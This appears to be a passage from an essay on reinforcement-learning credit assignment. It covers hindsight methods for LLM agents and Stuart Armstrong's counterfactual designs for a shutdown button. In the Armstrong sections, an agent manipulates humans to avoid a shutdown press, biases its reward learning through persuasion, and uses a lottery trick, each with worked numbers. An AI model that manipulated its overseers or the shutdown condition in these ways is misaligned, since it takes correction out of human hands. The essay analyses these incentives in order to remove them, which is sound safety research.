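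Mesnard and colleagues make the same point with two models of a drug that raises the recovery rate from one third to two thirds. In one model, a third of patients always recover, a third never do, and a third need the drug. In the other, the drug cures two thirds and prevents the rest from recovering. The estimated effect averages one third in both models, but its square averages 1/6 in the first and 1 in the second. They recommend using whichever model gives the less noisy estimates, even if it is wrong about individual patients. Such errors matter for Stiennon's agent, because its choices are meant to depend on what it observes.

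### What later work kept and changed

Work from 2026 still aims to separate skill from luck, but often does so without a classifier. *Look Back* (2026) uses a model of the environment to find the random influences that the agent doesn't control, then averages returns under the same influences to form a baseline. The gradient is unbiased if the model is exact, so error comes from an inaccurate model instead of from leakage. The paper contrasts this with letting a planner see future random events, which biases value estimates towards what an agent with foresight could achieve. *Skill or Luck?* (2024) had divided the return directly into a part that the agent's actions cause and a part outside its control, much as the poker analysts did.

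*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) includes a test of whether a method can tell skill from luck. The first of 100 actions selects one of two branches. On one, the program earns a reward if its last action is right. On the other, it gets a reward of similar size half the time, whatever it does. The first branch is better, but the version of hindsight credit assignment tested there fails because both branches end with the same observation, which leaves out the event that made the difference.

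Training language models raises the same problem, because a model may write a long argument or take many steps before the outcome is known. *Hindsight-Privileged RLVR* (2026) cites the work of Mesnard and colleagues as a way to reduce variance, but several recent methods are closer to the older approach of using the outcome itself. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) keeps the ratio of probabilities from 2019, but estimates it by putting the outcome in the language model's prompt and having the model judge how likely the action was, rather than by training a separate network. *RELACE* (2026) compares the probability a model assigns to an action it has already taken when it is shown the final outcome with the probability it assigns when it is not.

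These outcomes depend on the action, so the baseline argument above doesn't apply to them. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey, warns that knowing the outcome is not enough to separate luck from what an action contributed. It also discusses a method that replaces one of the model's turns with a default and measures the change in reward, and notes that changing the default changes what the method estimates.

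*Utilizing and Calibrating Hindsight Process Rewards via Reinforcement with Mutual Information Self-Evaluation* (2026) uses mutual information differently. It derives a reward that involves the information shared by an action and the rest of the episode, and training on this reward moves the policy towards the choices of an evaluator that can see the whole episode. In the method of Mesnard and colleagues, training removes information about the action from the summary, and the penalty does not change the policy.

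*DeltaTrace* (2026) stays closer to exact independence. It compares the action a language model took with a reference action drawn separately from the same policy. The average difference between the two continuations equals the action's advantage over the policy's usual behaviour, whether or not the continuations share random numbers.

### Armstrong's random event that the agent cannot influence

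Reward designers worry that an agent will change the conditions that determine its goals. Stuart Armstrong considers an agent with a button that a human may press. If the human presses it, the agent should pursue one utility function, such as one that rewards shutting down. If the human doesn't, the agent should pursue another. An ordinary agent that expects more utility from one of these may try to influence whether the human presses the button.

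Armstrong's *causal counterfactual* removes this incentive with a rare quantum event that either presses the button or stops it from being pressed. This event corresponds to Y, and the laws of physics make it independent of anything the agent does. The designer makes the agent care only about cases in which such an event happens, so the agent estimates the utility of each policy given that the event occurs.

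Suppose the agent expects a utility of 2 if the human presses the button and 10 if the human doesn't. The human will press it with probability 0.5, and the agent can reduce that probability to 0.1 by giving up 1 unit of utility. The two quantum events are equally likely.

| | Leave the human alone | Manipulate the human |
|---|---|---|
| Utility if the human's decision counts | 6 | 8.2 |
| Utility if only quantum events count | 6 | 5 |

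The manipulation no longer pays, because it has no effect on the quantum events.

Armstrong identified a serious drawback. The agent ignores every case in which a human presses the button, so it behaves as if no one could ever succeed in pressing it. It also plans for cases in which a human tries to press the button and the button mysteriously fails. People may resist the agent in those cases, which lowers its utility or gives it a new reason to manipulate them.

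An alternative, the *evidential counterfactual*, adjusts the agent's utilities so that it treats the probability of a press as fixed. If that probability is one half, the agent can arrange for the button to be pressed only if the agent wins a lottery with odds of one in a million, and it will then act as if it had a 50% chance of winning. The agent's own action determines which cases count as a press here.

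### What Armstrong means by "unbiased"

Armstrong applies the word "unbiased" to actions instead of estimates. An agent is uncertain which reward function is correct and will learn more later. An action is unbiased if the agent's expected future belief about the correct reward function, given that action, equals its present belief.

Suppose the agent assigns probability 0.5 to the humans wanting reward function R₀. If it asks them, its belief will become 1 or 0 with equal probability. The average is still 0.5, so asking is unbiased. If it persuades them, its belief will become 1 or 0.8 with equal probability. The average is then 0.9, so persuading them is biased.

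An unbiased action can still have an influence. The agent could build a robot that tosses a coin and presses the button if it lands heads. The probability of a press would still be one half, but the humans would no longer decide whether the button is pressed.

This distinction led to a correction in the comments on Armstrong's post. He had claimed that, with the causal counterfactual, the agent could affect the outcome only by biasing it. A commenter objected that this was true of no event in the set-up, because the agent could influence the human's button press without biasing it, for instance with the coin-tossing robot, and couldn't affect the quantum event at all. Armstrong agreed that he had been wrong. The causal counterfactual is unbiased and impossible to influence, while the evidential one is biased and open to influence.

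His proposed replacement corrects the agent's beliefs about the reward and doesn't need a quantum event. If an action would shift the expected belief, the agent subtracts the shift. In the persuasion example, the shift is 0.4, so future beliefs of 1 and 0.8 become 0.6 and 0.4, which brings the average back to 0.5. The agent can still learn from what it observes, but it can't expect to gain by shifting the average. If the subtraction would give a negative probability, the method uses the closest valid probabilities that keep the average the same.

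This also blocks the lottery trick. If the agent arranges for R₀ to be the correct reward only when it wins the lottery, it still gives R₀ a weight of almost one half when it loses. However, after a biasing action, the agent may follow a somewhat different reward from the one the humans now want.

### When the environment predicts the agent

All of these uses rely on some part of the world that doesn't respond to the agent's strategy, such as the shuffle in poker. Suppose a dealer could foresee that Alice would play aggressively, and therefore raised the chance of the flop that helps Bob from 10% to 30%. The corrections in the example would then average 0.3 · 11.7 − 0.7 · 1.3 = 2.6 small bets per hand, and Alice's corrected result would be too high by that amount because the analyst would be using the wrong probabilities.

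In reinforcement learning, the method can fail even when Φ is independent of the action. Take the earlier Newcomb problem in which the predictor fills the opaque box with probability p, the program's own probability of one-boxing. Given p, the contents of the box are independent of the action the program draws, so Φ can include them. Two-boxing brings 1 more whatever p is, so the policy gradient with respect to p is −1. But raising p also makes the box more likely to be full, so the expected return actually changes at a rate of +9.

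The missing 10 is the effect of p on the predictor. The policy gradient derivation assumes that θ affects the outcome only through the actions, and this assumption fails when the predictor reads the policy. A better baseline can't restore the missing term because it only reduces noise. The program learns to two-box, like the agent built on a logical inductor. Stiennon's earlier-stage exploration addresses this problem because the predictor can predict the explored action.

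People can predict the agent's policy even though they can't predict Armstrong's quantum event. If they foresee that the agent will disregard a real button press, they may refuse to switch the agent on, whether or not the quantum event would have happened. Making the condition independent of the agent prevents it from gaining by manipulating that condition, but other events can still depend on what people expect the agent to do.
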